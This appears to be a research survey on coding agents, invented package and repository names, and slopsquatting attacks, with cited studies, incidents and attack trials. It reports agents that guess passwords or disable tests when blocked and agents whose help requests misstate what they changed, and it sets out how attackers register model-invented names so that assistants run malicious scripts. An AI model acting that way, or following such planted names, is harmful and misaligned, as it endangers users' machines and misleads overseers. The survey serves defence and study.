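Runs with a meltdown were longer than other runs, even when only runs with a fault were compared, so Jha and colleagues calculated the effect of having the harness stop every run after a set number of steps. A limit of five steps would have prevented 50% of the meltdowns but cut off 36% of the successful fault-free runs. A limit of 20 would have cut off 4% of those runs but prevented 5% of the meltdowns.

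Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a tool that lets agents hand a problem to a person. They blocked software repair tasks with faults such as a read-only folder and identified the step at which an agent had enough evidence that it needed help. Without the tool, agents made an average of 39 more tool calls after that point, and 34% of runs reached the 80-step limit. Adding the tool and instructions for using it reduced that share to 6.7%. Success on tasks without a fault changed by no more than four percentage points for any of the eight models.

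Unsafe requests after that point fell from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%. Both figures are far below the Cornell rate, largely because Chen and colleagues counted only five kinds of act, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests. They did not count weakened connections. They also treated a failed attempt to change a read-only folder's permissions as part of a reasonable diagnosis, though it would normally be unsafe under the Cornell codebook.

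The rate also varied widely between models. Without the tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made an unsafe request in 18.0% of runs with a lasting obstacle, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some agents asked for help too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, they did so without having changed any code, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra. When agents asked for help with a lasting fault, they almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but 36% of their reports gave an incomplete account of what they had already changed or tested.

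## Package names that do not exist: how often models invent them

When a program stops because a package is missing, an agent usually tries to install it. Language models sometimes invent the package name. If nobody has registered that name, the installation fails and does little direct harm, but the name becomes dangerous once someone registers it and uploads code.

### How a model arrives at a wrong name

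A model generates a package name piece by piece from patterns in its training data, as it does any other text. Without a search tool, it cannot check the name against a registry. Package names follow loose conventions, so a nonexistent name can look normal.

Sometimes a model merges two real names. The security company Aikido traces the invented name `react-codeshift` to the real packages `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. An Aikido researcher has since registered the invented name.

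Other errors come from confusing packages with modules, the units of code inside them. A Python programmer installs the package `scikit-learn` but writes `import sklearn`, using the name of its module. If a module appears in a model's training data mainly in import lines, the model may put the module's name in an install command. That name can match no package at all or a package published by someone else.

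Models also extend naming conventions too far. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, called a scope, and publish packages under it. Programs built with the web framework Ember import `@ember/service`, which looks like a package in Ember's scope but comes inside Ember's main package. Models treat it as a separate package to install. Outsiders can't publish in Ember's scope, so an attacker can't register this name.

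*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested further explanations for 76,489 Python package names that models had invented. Of these names, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so models sometimes answer for the wrong language. Only 0.17% were packages that had since disappeared from PyPI. Simple misspellings were also a minority, since 13.4% of the names differed from the nearest real one by one or two characters and 48.6% differed by six or more.

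Spelling distance doesn't show how a model arrived at a name, although some writers seem to assume it does. A news article by 張 (2026), *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom dependencies"), classifies 38% of invented names as mergers of two real ones, 13% as near-misspellings and 51% as pure inventions. These shares add up to 102% and closely resemble those of Spracklen and colleagues' distance groups.

### From a wrong name to a stranger's code

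Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models tend to invent, so that anyone who follows a model's suggestion installs the attacker's code. The attacker asks popular models ordinary programming questions, collects the package names from the answers and looks for ones missing from the registry. The attacker then uploads malicious code under some of those names. When a developer later asks a similar question, the model may produce the same name, and the install command now installs the malicious package instead of failing. The attacker never has to contact the developer or tamper with the model.

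Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Collecting invented package names on the scale of that study costs only about $1,160 in model fees.

When a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the "package not found" error often exposes the mistake. If an attacker registers the name, that error no longer appears, and an agent with permission to install packages can run the attacker's code before anyone has checked the name.

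### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested three commercial GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open models, which users can download and run themselves. The prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks that a language model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

Import lines name modules rather than packages, so the code alone did not show which packages it needed. The researchers collected install commands, but these appeared in only 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code required and, in a separate question, which packages would be useful for the task. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from a January 2024 list of PyPI or npm packages.

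The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. The often-quoted 19.7% therefore mostly reflects the 13 open models and is a poor estimate for commercial assistants. Most of the names also came from direct requests for package lists, where a model may mention packages it would not use in a program.

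The baseline may be too high for another reason. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) points out that Python's built-in modules, such as `math`, come with the language and never appear on PyPI, so an evaluation that checks names only against that registry counts them as invented. In its tests of eight small open models, correcting this lowered the average rate of invented Python packages from 32.3% to 24.7%. Churilov, who first used Spracklen and colleagues' package lists, found no built-in modules among the names counted as invented, so it is unclear how much this affects the 2024 figures.

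An attacker who wants to exploit invented package names needs ones that models repeat. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A low temperature setting may explain some of this repetition. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model's answers almost deterministic. If they kept that setting for the repeat test, people using ordinary settings would see more variation.

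Names recurred much less across models. Of the distinct invented names, 81% appeared in only one model's output, so an attacker who studied one model would learn little about most of the names that others invent.

### Five newer models and two ways to count

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 199,840 answers. Churilov took package names from the install commands and import lines in those answers rather than asking the models to list packages. For Python, Churilov excluded import names known to belong to a real package with a different name.

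In November 2026, Churilov checked the remaining names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if all four checks agreed. A name registered after the model's answer still counted as hallucinated, because no package had that name when the model wrote it.

The study reports two rates:

- **The rate per package mention** is the number of invented package references divided by all package references. It estimates the chance that a given name in the model's output is wrong.
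- **The rate per generation** is the number of answers with at least one invented reference divided by all answers, including those that mention no package. It estimates how often a request leads to an invented name.

| Model | Per mention | Per generation | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
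| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention but the lowest per generation. It refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Those answers contain no package names, so they lower the rate per generation without affecting the rate per mention.

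GPT-5.4-mini invented fewer package names than Claude Haiku 4.5 because it mentioned far fewer packages. It invented 982 of about 19,600 references, while Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 1,098 of about 30,200. Excluding unusable answers raises GPT-5.4-mini's rate per generation from 2.15% to about 3.1%, the third highest of the five models. Churilov also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it might do better in normal use.

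Per mention, the differences between Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini are small enough to be due to chance.

### What has changed since 2024

Churilov concludes that the newer models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024, and that open models no longer lag behind commercial ones. The finding about open models rests on DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the study. Small open models still invent many more names. The eight that Djire and colleagues tested, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, did so at an average rate of 29.7% across four programming languages.

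For the first conclusion, Churilov compares the new rates with the 3.59% that Spracklen and colleagues reported for GPT-4 Turbo, their best model. That figure covers only Python, where the lowest of the newer rates is 4.38%. The three GPT models of 2024 together invented about 4.5% of their Python names, so the rates show no clear improvement in Python. But the two studies collected names differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

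In 2024, models invented package names more often for JavaScript than for Python, at average rates of 21.3% and 15.8%. In 2026, all five models had higher rates for Python than for JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points per mention. Churilov suggests, but did not test, that Python's naming habits are harder to learn because package names mix several styles and often differ from module names.

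Measurement may account for part of the gap. To recognise packages whose import name differs from their package name, Churilov used a table of about 1,157 Python import names, so rarer mismatches still count as inventions even when the import line is correct. This correction applied only to Python.

The rates also depend on the prompts. Across the five models, invented names accounted for 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions for the two sets of Stack Overflow questions and 4.8% to 5.4% for the two sets of machine-written tasks. Neither kind of prompt was sampled from what developers ask agents to do. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so models trained on them may have done better than they would on new prompts.

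### The 104 names that all five models invent

All five models had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42%. Most invented names came from only one or a few models.

An attacker who registers a package name that all five models invent could reach users of all five. Because the models share these names, a single company is unlikely to solve the problem by retraining its own model. Churilov suggests that the shared names come from public tutorials that call a package by its module name or an informal name, and from conventions that all the models extend in the same way.

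Not all 104 names are open to attackers. Four are in Ember's npm scope. The security company Socket judged that the other 12 npm names could be registered. PyPI's security team reported that its rules allowed 41 names on an earlier version of the list to be registered, but did not say which ones.

More than half of the shared names (54) are one character away from a registered package. People make one-character mistakes too, and attackers exploited them long before language models existed. Neither Churilov nor Spracklen and colleagues measured how often programmers get a package name wrong, so their rates cannot show that models get names wrong more often than programmers do. Models could still make these mistakes more useful to attackers by giving many people the same wrong name.

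### Why many quoted figures are too high

The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave higher figures: 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions, 127 shared names and 53 names that an outsider could register. They checked the models' output against package lists from 2025, which lacked packages registered since then. They also counted many correct import lines as inventions because the module and its package had different names.

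For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks reduced the number of invented references from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Another 11 were uncertain, and one was a spelling variant of a real package. The other models' rates also fell by about a fifth.

The figure of 127 shared names was wrong even by the old method, because the stored data contained 139. Churilov did not produce a new estimate of how many can be registered. 張's article repeated all the old figures in October 2026, a month before the correction. Anyone who relies on such accounts will overstate the current rates by about a quarter.

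The remaining errors do not all bias the results in the same direction. The study overlooks packages listed in requirements files and install commands for tools such as uv and yarn, so it may have missed invented names there.

### Do people register the invented names?

Churilov reported the shared names privately to PyPI and Socket on 29 April 2026 and accidentally published the full list a day later. The list stayed public until 7 November, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

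People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. The proportion was almost the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178).

Names that all five models invent are more common than the rest and might attract registrations even without being published. Churilov's main test therefore compared them with unpublished names that exactly four models invent, matching the groups by frequency and length. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +2.5.

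The test could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in registrations from 1% to about 10.5%. The interval appears to rule out any increase above 2.5 percentage points, but without the two registrations in the comparison group, that limit would have been about 4.2 points.

Publication also gave the names little exposure. Churilov knows of only 20 downloads of the archived list and one public copy of the repository, and PyPI's rules blocked registration of more than half of the Python names on the list. The result therefore gives little reason to think that it would be safe to widely publicise a list of names that attackers could register.

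Only one of the 25 registrations, an npm package, was found to contain malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. The publisher of one described it as a reservation, and the other was the only registration from the published list. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Researchers and defenders register such names too, so the count does not show how many attackers were involved.

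The models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. npm has replaced 13 of these packages with its own placeholders, and the other ten are gone from PyPI. Models can therefore keep recommending a name after a registry has removed the package as dangerous, although this doesn't show that attackers chose the names because models suggested them.

### Agents that can look names up

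The models Churilov tested had no tools. An agent that can search the web or query a registry might catch a wrong name before installing anything.

Early evidence comes from Park's *Slopsquatting*, published by the security company Trend Micro in 2025. Park gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models without agent tools, then manually ran the ten tasks that had produced the most invented package names in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the number of invented names. Cursor, which had extra tools for reading current documentation, breaking tasks into steps and searching the web, produced the fewest, but all three still invented some.

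This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Park chose the ten tasks on which the models had done worst, so a second attempt would probably have gone better even without new tools. The tasks were also unusual, since they involved several very recent libraries at once and some included library names that did not exist. An agent that used such a name was following a bad request, which is a different failure from inventing a name on its own.

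*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu et al., 2026) found that Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, given ordinary instructions, ran install commands for non-existent packages in about 1% to 3% of cases. The test did not isolate the effect of looking up package names.

Spracklen and colleagues tested lookup more directly, though with models that answer once and do not act as agents. They searched a database of real packages for the five closest matches to each prompt and added them to the prompt. The rate of invented names fell from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama and from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder. Asking the models to check their own suggestions helped less, lowering the rates to 25.5% and 13.0%.

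Djire and colleagues repeated the database test with their eight small models, and the average rate of invented names fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. But for JavaScript the rate rose in seven of the eight models, and the average increase across all eight was 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect a problem with the npm database or the way they searched it. A lookup tool that returns poor matches can apparently lead models to invent more names.

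The timing of the lookup also matters. A search before the model chooses a package can lead it to a suitable one. A later check that tests only whether the name exists will reject unregistered names, which would have failed to install anyway, but accept any name an attacker has already registered.

A harmless but wrong package can also pass the existence check. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The PyPI package with that name formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. Some tools check more than existence. For example, the detector for small local models in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) also treats suspicious package metadata as a warning.

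These percentages do not measure the share of an agent's installations that go wrong. Much of an agent's work uses packages that the project already has. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new library. That figure omits packages that an agent installs while working but does not record in the project, which carry the same risk.

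## Invented package names that someone registered: react-codeshift and other incidents

Security firms have described several incidents on npm and PyPI as slopsquatting. In the two cases where a model most clearly invented the package name, a researcher registered it before any attacker did, and no one was harmed. In the cases where the package contained harmful or intrusive code, no first-hand report shows that a model invented the name.

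Most of the firms behind these reports sell tools that detect or block bad packages, so they benefit from attention to a new threat. Their accounts of code and timelines are often detailed enough for others to check, but the firms usually label a package as slopsquatting based on how its name looks.

### How skill files spread react-codeshift

Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered `react-codeshift` on npm on 14 January 2026, as he describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. He had been looking for `npx` commands that refer to unpublished packages. `npx` runs a tool from an npm package and offers to download the package if the machine doesn't have it. By the time he registered the name, 237 GitHub repositories contained it.

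The invented name combines the names of two real tools that rewrite code automatically, `jscodeshift` for JavaScript in general and `react-codemod` for programs built with the React library. Eriksen traced it to a single commit (a saved set of changes) from 17 October 2025, which added 47 machine-written skill files to a public collection of plugins for coding agents. A skill file is a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of the 47 included instructions to run `npx react-codeshift`, with realistic paths to files inside the nonexistent package.

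Eriksen found no sign that a person had reviewed the files. He did not identify the model or reproduce the error. A person could have mixed up the two tools, but the invented paths and the large batch of generated files make a model the more likely source.

Nearly all the copies came from forking, which duplicates a whole repository on GitHub. About 100 forks kept the React skill file in its original location, one user copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. The 237 repositories therefore contain copies of one mistake, and none was a major project. daily.dev wrongly summarises the finding as downloads from 237 repositories, but Eriksen found only that they contained the package name.

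A skill file can spread an invented package name much further than a chat answer can, because any agent that loads the file receives the name as an instruction, whichever model it uses. Eriksen argues that people also check skill files less carefully than code because such files look like documentation.

The original file seems to have changed since. A March 2026 audit of the React skill on skills.sh describes commands that use `jscodeshift` and `codemod` instead. Forks made before such a correction keep the old commands unless their owners update them.

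### Who downloaded the empty package?

The package had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the first-day downloads to security scanners and mirrors (servers that copy the registry). A new release normally gets 60 to 100 such downloads and then none, so he concludes that the later 12 came from agents following the skill files.

npm's public statistics cannot confirm this. They count downloads without showing who made them, which program started them or whether the code ran. A developer who tried the command, an automated build or a late scanner would look the same as an agent. The counts do not give the number of affected machines either. One build server can download a package many times, while a company's own mirror can serve many users from a single download. People can also manipulate the figures. McCarty (2025), in *Russian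 hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages*, describes attackers who made their packages appear to have millions of downloads.

A wider study by the same researcher shows that the other explanations are realistic, because a wrong name in written instructions can attract steady downloads even if no model invented it. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen reports that he registered 128 unclaimed names from ordinary documentation and scripts, and that they drew 121,539 downloads in about seven months. Some names came from confusing a tool with its package. For instance, `depcruise` had 15,637 downloads, although the real package is `dependency-cruiser`. Eriksen suggests automated builds and individual developers as possible sources of the downloads.

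The study also gives some support to his estimate of scanner traffic. He registered 14 of the names in July 2025 and publishes individual download figures for 14 packages. If these are the same packages, four of them had fewer than 100 downloads in about six months, so scanners do seem to stop downloading a package soon after it is registered.

However, he registered the other 114 names in January 2026. At 60 to 100 scanner downloads each, those releases alone would have produced about 6,800 to 11,400 downloads. Those downloads may explain part of the peak of 4,236 on 16 January, which he presents as a sign of growing use.

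Agents remain a plausible source of the `react-codeshift` installations because the name appeared mainly in files written for agents. Proving this would require records of which program started each installation. The investigation of company documentation that Schneier relayed had such records.

### The earlier huggingface-cli demonstration

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had run a similar experiment on PyPI two years earlier. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Lanyado asked four models thousands of programming questions and found the nonexistent package `huggingface-cli` among their answers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, offered a command-line tool with that name, but it came in the package `huggingface_hub`.

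Lanyado uploaded an empty package named `huggingface-cli`, and a second named `blabladsa123` to estimate how many downloads came from scanners. In three months, he counted more than 30,000 downloads of `huggingface-cli` that he considered authentic. This test was better controlled than the `react-codeshift` one because of the second package, but Lanyado did not publish that package's download count or show how he adjusted for scanner downloads.

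*Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news report on the experiment, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024. It notes that some of these may have resulted from bad forum advice or users' own mistakes. Either figure suggests substantial demand for the wrong name, but neither shows how much of that demand came from models.

Lanyado also found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories. The installation instructions for an Alibaba research project included the wrong command, so anyone who followed them would have installed Lanyado's package, even without using a model. A report from The Register in the AI Incident Database identifies the project as GraphTranslator and says the instructions have since been corrected. Nobody has shown whether a model wrote the wrong command or a person confused the tool's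 name with the name of its package.

### PhantomRaven and unused-imports

A malicious package is a case of slopsquatting only if a model supplied its name to the victim. In typosquatting, the attacker imitates a real package's name and waits for people to mistype or misread it. An attacker with a stolen publisher account can add malicious code to the real package, so users receive it even when they enter the right package name.

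The npm package `unused-imports` is a common example of alleged slopsquatting. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas says the package is malicious but only "potentially" an intentional case, and that Aikido cannot prove what attackers intend. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, which Durnas suggests came from AI recommendations, existing dependencies or outdated documentation.

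The package was part of PhantomRaven, a campaign that Koi Security first described in October 2025. Koi found 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Each contained only a harmless greeting and a dependency listed by web address. During installation, npm fetched that dependency from the author's server and ran its install script. The author could change the script without publishing a new version on npm, and scanners that checked only the registry would not detect it.

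Koi suggests that a model might recommend `unused-imports` instead of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an add-on for the code checker ESLint, but it reports no test in which a model did so. It also says that victims installed the packages because AI recommended them, but gives no evidence of what they asked or what a model answered.

People could easily make the same mistake, because ESLint lets them omit the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in some settings files. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages and also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they say the attacker chose some of the names hoping that developers would omit a prefix. Sonatype (2025), in *PhantomRaven*, found 83 others and said they imitated brands such as Adobe and Airbnb or posed as tools for AI systems.

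In a June 2026 broadcast by OpenSourceMalware, Paul McCarty identified the author as a known bug-bounty researcher, someone who earns rewards for reporting security flaws to companies. McCarty said this researcher mostly uses dependency confusion. This method works without a model inventing a name, because the researcher publishes a package under the name of a company's private one so that the company's tools download the public version.

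The firms also disagree about how harmful the code was. Koi said it was stealing passwords and access tokens. Misal and Raj found that it collected email addresses, machine details and build system information, but that no credentials appeared to have left the victims' machines. The packages' author told them the data was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. They had classified the packages as malware because the code collected more than a simple test needed, the packages disclosed no research purpose, and the author kept changing accounts. They later softened their wording.

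*PhantomRaven Wave 5* (Mend.io, 2026) describes 33 further packages and still classifies the campaign as credential theft. The code it publishes collects email addresses, user names and system details, but not passwords or access tokens. The package author's server could have sent different code to other visitors, so credential theft remains possible. None of these firms documents a stolen credential or a later break-in.

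### Other names with an uncertain origin

McCarty also presents `events-channel` as a hallucinated name that an attacker exploited. The npm package had 168,000 downloads and was still available in June 2026. He had seen it in homemade servers that connect models to tools. But he and his co-host also call it a typosquat, and he notes that an old package is named `event-channel`. He does not show a model producing the name or identify anyone harmed.

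In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware reported a clearly malicious campaign in *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. Importing one of the packages downloaded a program that gave attackers remote access and could steal data. Although the title describes the campaign as slopsquatting, the article says only that the package names appear to be slopsquatted or randomly generated.

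Sonatype gives a simpler explanation in *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*. It says the attackers seem to have combined recurring terms automatically, producing names such as `dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery`. Neither firm tested whether models suggest these names, and neither identified a victim.

The roughly 1% registration rate in Churilov's study is not an attack rate, partly because researchers also publish many suspicious packages. McCarty estimates that bug-bounty researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public database, between October 2024 and January 2025.

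### The Mastra compromise

On 17 June 2026, attackers compromised Mastra, a set of npm packages for building AI agents. According to Schipper, whose company sells automated code review, they used a stolen publisher account and an imitation package. Schipper cites the attack as evidence that state-backed attackers now use slopsquatting, but that term means registering package names that AI models invent.

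According to Microsoft's first-hand account (2026), the attackers took over a maintainer's npm account. Snyk says it belonged to a former contributor whose access nobody had revoked. The attackers used it to publish new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages, each with one added dependency, `easy-day-js`. This package imitated `dayjs`, a date library with about 57 million weekly downloads, and copied its author name and repository address.

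The attackers had first published a clean version of `easy-day-js`. About 18 hours later, they released one with a malicious install script, and the altered Mastra packages followed 19 minutes after that. Anyone who then installed or updated an affected package received the malicious dependency automatically.

The attacker used a stolen account to deliver `easy-day-js` to users as an added dependency, and the name's resemblance to `dayjs` made it look less suspicious. The attack did not require a model to suggest the package or a developer to mistype `dayjs`. Checking that every package existed would not have stopped it, but a waiting period, which makes a package manager refuse very new versions, could have.

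The harm is also better documented than in the other cases. The code searched for cryptocurrency wallets and copied browser history, and Microsoft saw the attackers install another backdoor on some machines. Microsoft attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group.

Agents can also choose malicious packages whose names they did not invent. A summary on daily.dev describes PromptMink, another North Korean campaign, in which attackers wrote package descriptions to appeal to coding agents. Claude Opus co-authored a commit that added one of the packages to a real project, which links an agent to the choice more directly than download counts do.

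### The incidents by strength of evidence

The table starts with the cases where the evidence for a model-invented name is strongest.

| Incident | Did a model invent the name? | Was the code harmful? | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes, models suggested it before Lanyado registered it | No, the package was empty | None |
| `react-codeshift` | Very likely, since the name came from machine-written skill files | No, the package was empty | None |
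| `events-channel` | Claimed, but without a published model test | Reported as malicious | No identified victim |
| PhantomRaven, including `unused-imports` | Not shown, and shortened or private names are plausible explanations | It collected personal and system data without consent | Data collection, but no confirmed credential theft |
| August 2026 npm campaign | Not shown, and automatic word combinations are more likely | Yes, it installed remote-access malware | No identified victim |
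| Mastra | No, attackers used a stolen account and an imitation package | Yes, it searched for wallets and installed backdoors | Compromised machines |

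## Invented repository and skill names: tests on working assistants

A project's address on GitHub has two parts, the owner's account name and the project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name. When a developer tells an agent to "clone this project" (download a full copy), the agent has to supply the owner. If it doesn't search, the model fills in the name from memory and may give the wrong account or one that doesn't exist. As with slopsquatting, an attacker can register an owner name that models often invent and publish a fake project there.

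Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this attack "HalluSquatting" in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. They tested it on commercial coding assistants and on general assistants that install skills.

### Why recent projects fare worse

The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none with a search tool, for the command to clone each of 15 projects. They repeated each request 100 times per model. The repository owner was wrong in 0.9% of answers about five projects from 2013 to 2018, and in 92.4% of answers about ten projects from 2025 that were trending on GitHub.

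A model's training data cannot identify the owner of a project that appeared after the data ends. Spira and colleagues found that models named a recent project's owner correctly only when the project predated their training cutoff. Popularity may also matter, because the old projects each had more than 180,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and the recent ones had at most about 51,000. The study did not include old but obscure projects, whose owners models might also get wrong.

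Only 27% of the answers about recent projects named an owner that an attacker could register. Many other wrong answers named an account that already belonged to someone else, and some contained a placeholder such as "username". As with package names, models from different companies often invented the same owner, commonly by using the project's name as the owner's.

### How much a web search helps

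Working assistants can look up the address but do not always do so. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in about 15% of 500 runs on the recent projects. It produced a usable address in 287 runs, and 235 of those addresses (82%) were wrong.

Most models did much better in Cursor CLI, another coding assistant. Four of the six tested there searched in most runs and gave a wrong address only 1.5% to 8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 runs that produced an address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs and was wrong 71.5% of the time.

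In a further 1,500 runs in Cursor CLI, the researchers varied the wording of the request. When the agent searched, 93.4% of its addresses were correct, compared with 0.9% when it did not. Wording affected how often the agent searched, but the effect differed between models. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when told to clone a project and in 2% when asked to print the command for cloning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 21% of runs when told to clone the project and in 49% when asked to print the command.

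Product updates can also change the error rate. With Gemini 3 Flash and the same test project, a January 2026 version of Cursor CLI gave a wrong address in 65% to 75% of runs. The April version did so in about 6% of runs when told to clone the project, but still in 90% when asked to print the command.

### Complete attacks on coding assistants

For the full attack, Spira and colleagues registered the owner name that models most often invented for one trending project and published a harmless copy of the project under that name. After the assistant had downloaded the copy, they added malicious files on their own test machine. Each row of the table covers 20 trials.

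| Assistant and model | What the attack made the agent do | Fetched the impostor | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Run a malicious script | 7 | 5 (25%) |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Misuse its own tools | 7 | 4 (20%) |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Run a malicious script | 17 | 6 (30%) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Run a malicious script | 10 | 4 (20%) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Misuse its own tools | 10 | 7 (35%) |
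| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Run a malicious script | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Run a malicious script | 7 | 7 (35%) |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Run a malicious script | 11 | 9 (45%) |

The paper's headline rates differ because they measure different stages. The 92.4% is how often models without a search tool gave the wrong owner. The 20% to 65% range is the share of trials in which an assistant fetched the impostor and then did what the attacker wanted. The abstract also gives "up to 85%" for cloning. This matches Cursor CLI, which fetched the impostor 17 times out of 20, but Windsurf fetched it every time.

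Twenty trials per product are too few to rank the products. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%, and Windsurf's 13 successes with a true rate of about 43% to 82%. All the trials also used the same project, and the rates depend on the model and version. In a separate test, a Grok model in Cursor CLI produced the impostor's address in only 28 of 100 runs.

Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the project's introductory notes immediately after cloning it and acted on them. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat generally did so only after a harmless follow-up from the user, such as a question about how to run the project.

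### General assistants that install skills

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands and download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Each skill has a display title and a separate identifier, and the assistant needs the identifier to install the skill. The assistant may instead make up an identifier that nobody has registered, by dropping a word from the title or converting the whole title.

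Across 14 skills, OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 trials. The researchers had picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause this mistake, so the 91% rate does not apply to ClawHub as a whole. But one of the 14 was the second-most-downloaded skill on the site, and four models failed to install the right version in any of the 40 attempts.

ClawHub's own installation guide caused part of the problem. It repeats the word "skill" so often that models seem to treat it as filler and drop it from names. When the researchers gave six models the guide and asked for an install command, 48 of 60 answers contained the same wrong identifier. Rewording the guide cut that number to 17, although Claude Opus 4.6 still made the mistake every time. These results are direct evidence that agents can pick up errors from the files they read.

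Spira and colleagues report overall attack rates of 40% to 100% for OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. Each figure is the product of the success rates in two tests of ten trials each. One test measured how often the assistant fetched the impostor, and the other measured how often a malicious skill worked once it was installed and the user asked for it. The lowest figure came from OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex, which inspected the skill's scripts and sometimes refused to run them. The rates are imprecise because even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 72%.

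### When users ask for a recommendation

A user may also ask which skill to install without naming one. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 such requests to 12 configurations (four standalone models and eight agents). A third of the requests came from developer forums, and the rest described real published skills. The researchers counted a name as hallucinated if they could not find it in skill registries or on GitHub.

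Depending on the configuration, 6.5% to 62.0% of the distinct names recommended were hallucinated. These percentages don't measure the chance that a request leads to a hallucinated name, because the systems often recommended nothing. Claude Code, for example, gave no name for 90.9% of requests, and 81 of the 234 distinct names it produced were hallucinated.

The study's counts are also hard to reconcile. The hallucinated names listed for each configuration add up to 18,338, but the analysis of names shared between configurations includes only 6,212 hallucination events. The two analyses apparently used different sets of names.

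Yuan and colleagues gave seven configurations the same 500 requests ten times each to see how often invented names recur. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated a name for a request, the name it invented most often appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs. For the open models, the average was only 1.5 to 2.0 runs.

The 500 most common hallucinated names accounted for 57% of all hallucinated recommendations in this experiment. An attacker who registered that many names would probably catch a smaller share in practice, because the researchers chose the names and measured their coverage on the same answers. Other users would ask different questions and receive some names not on the list.

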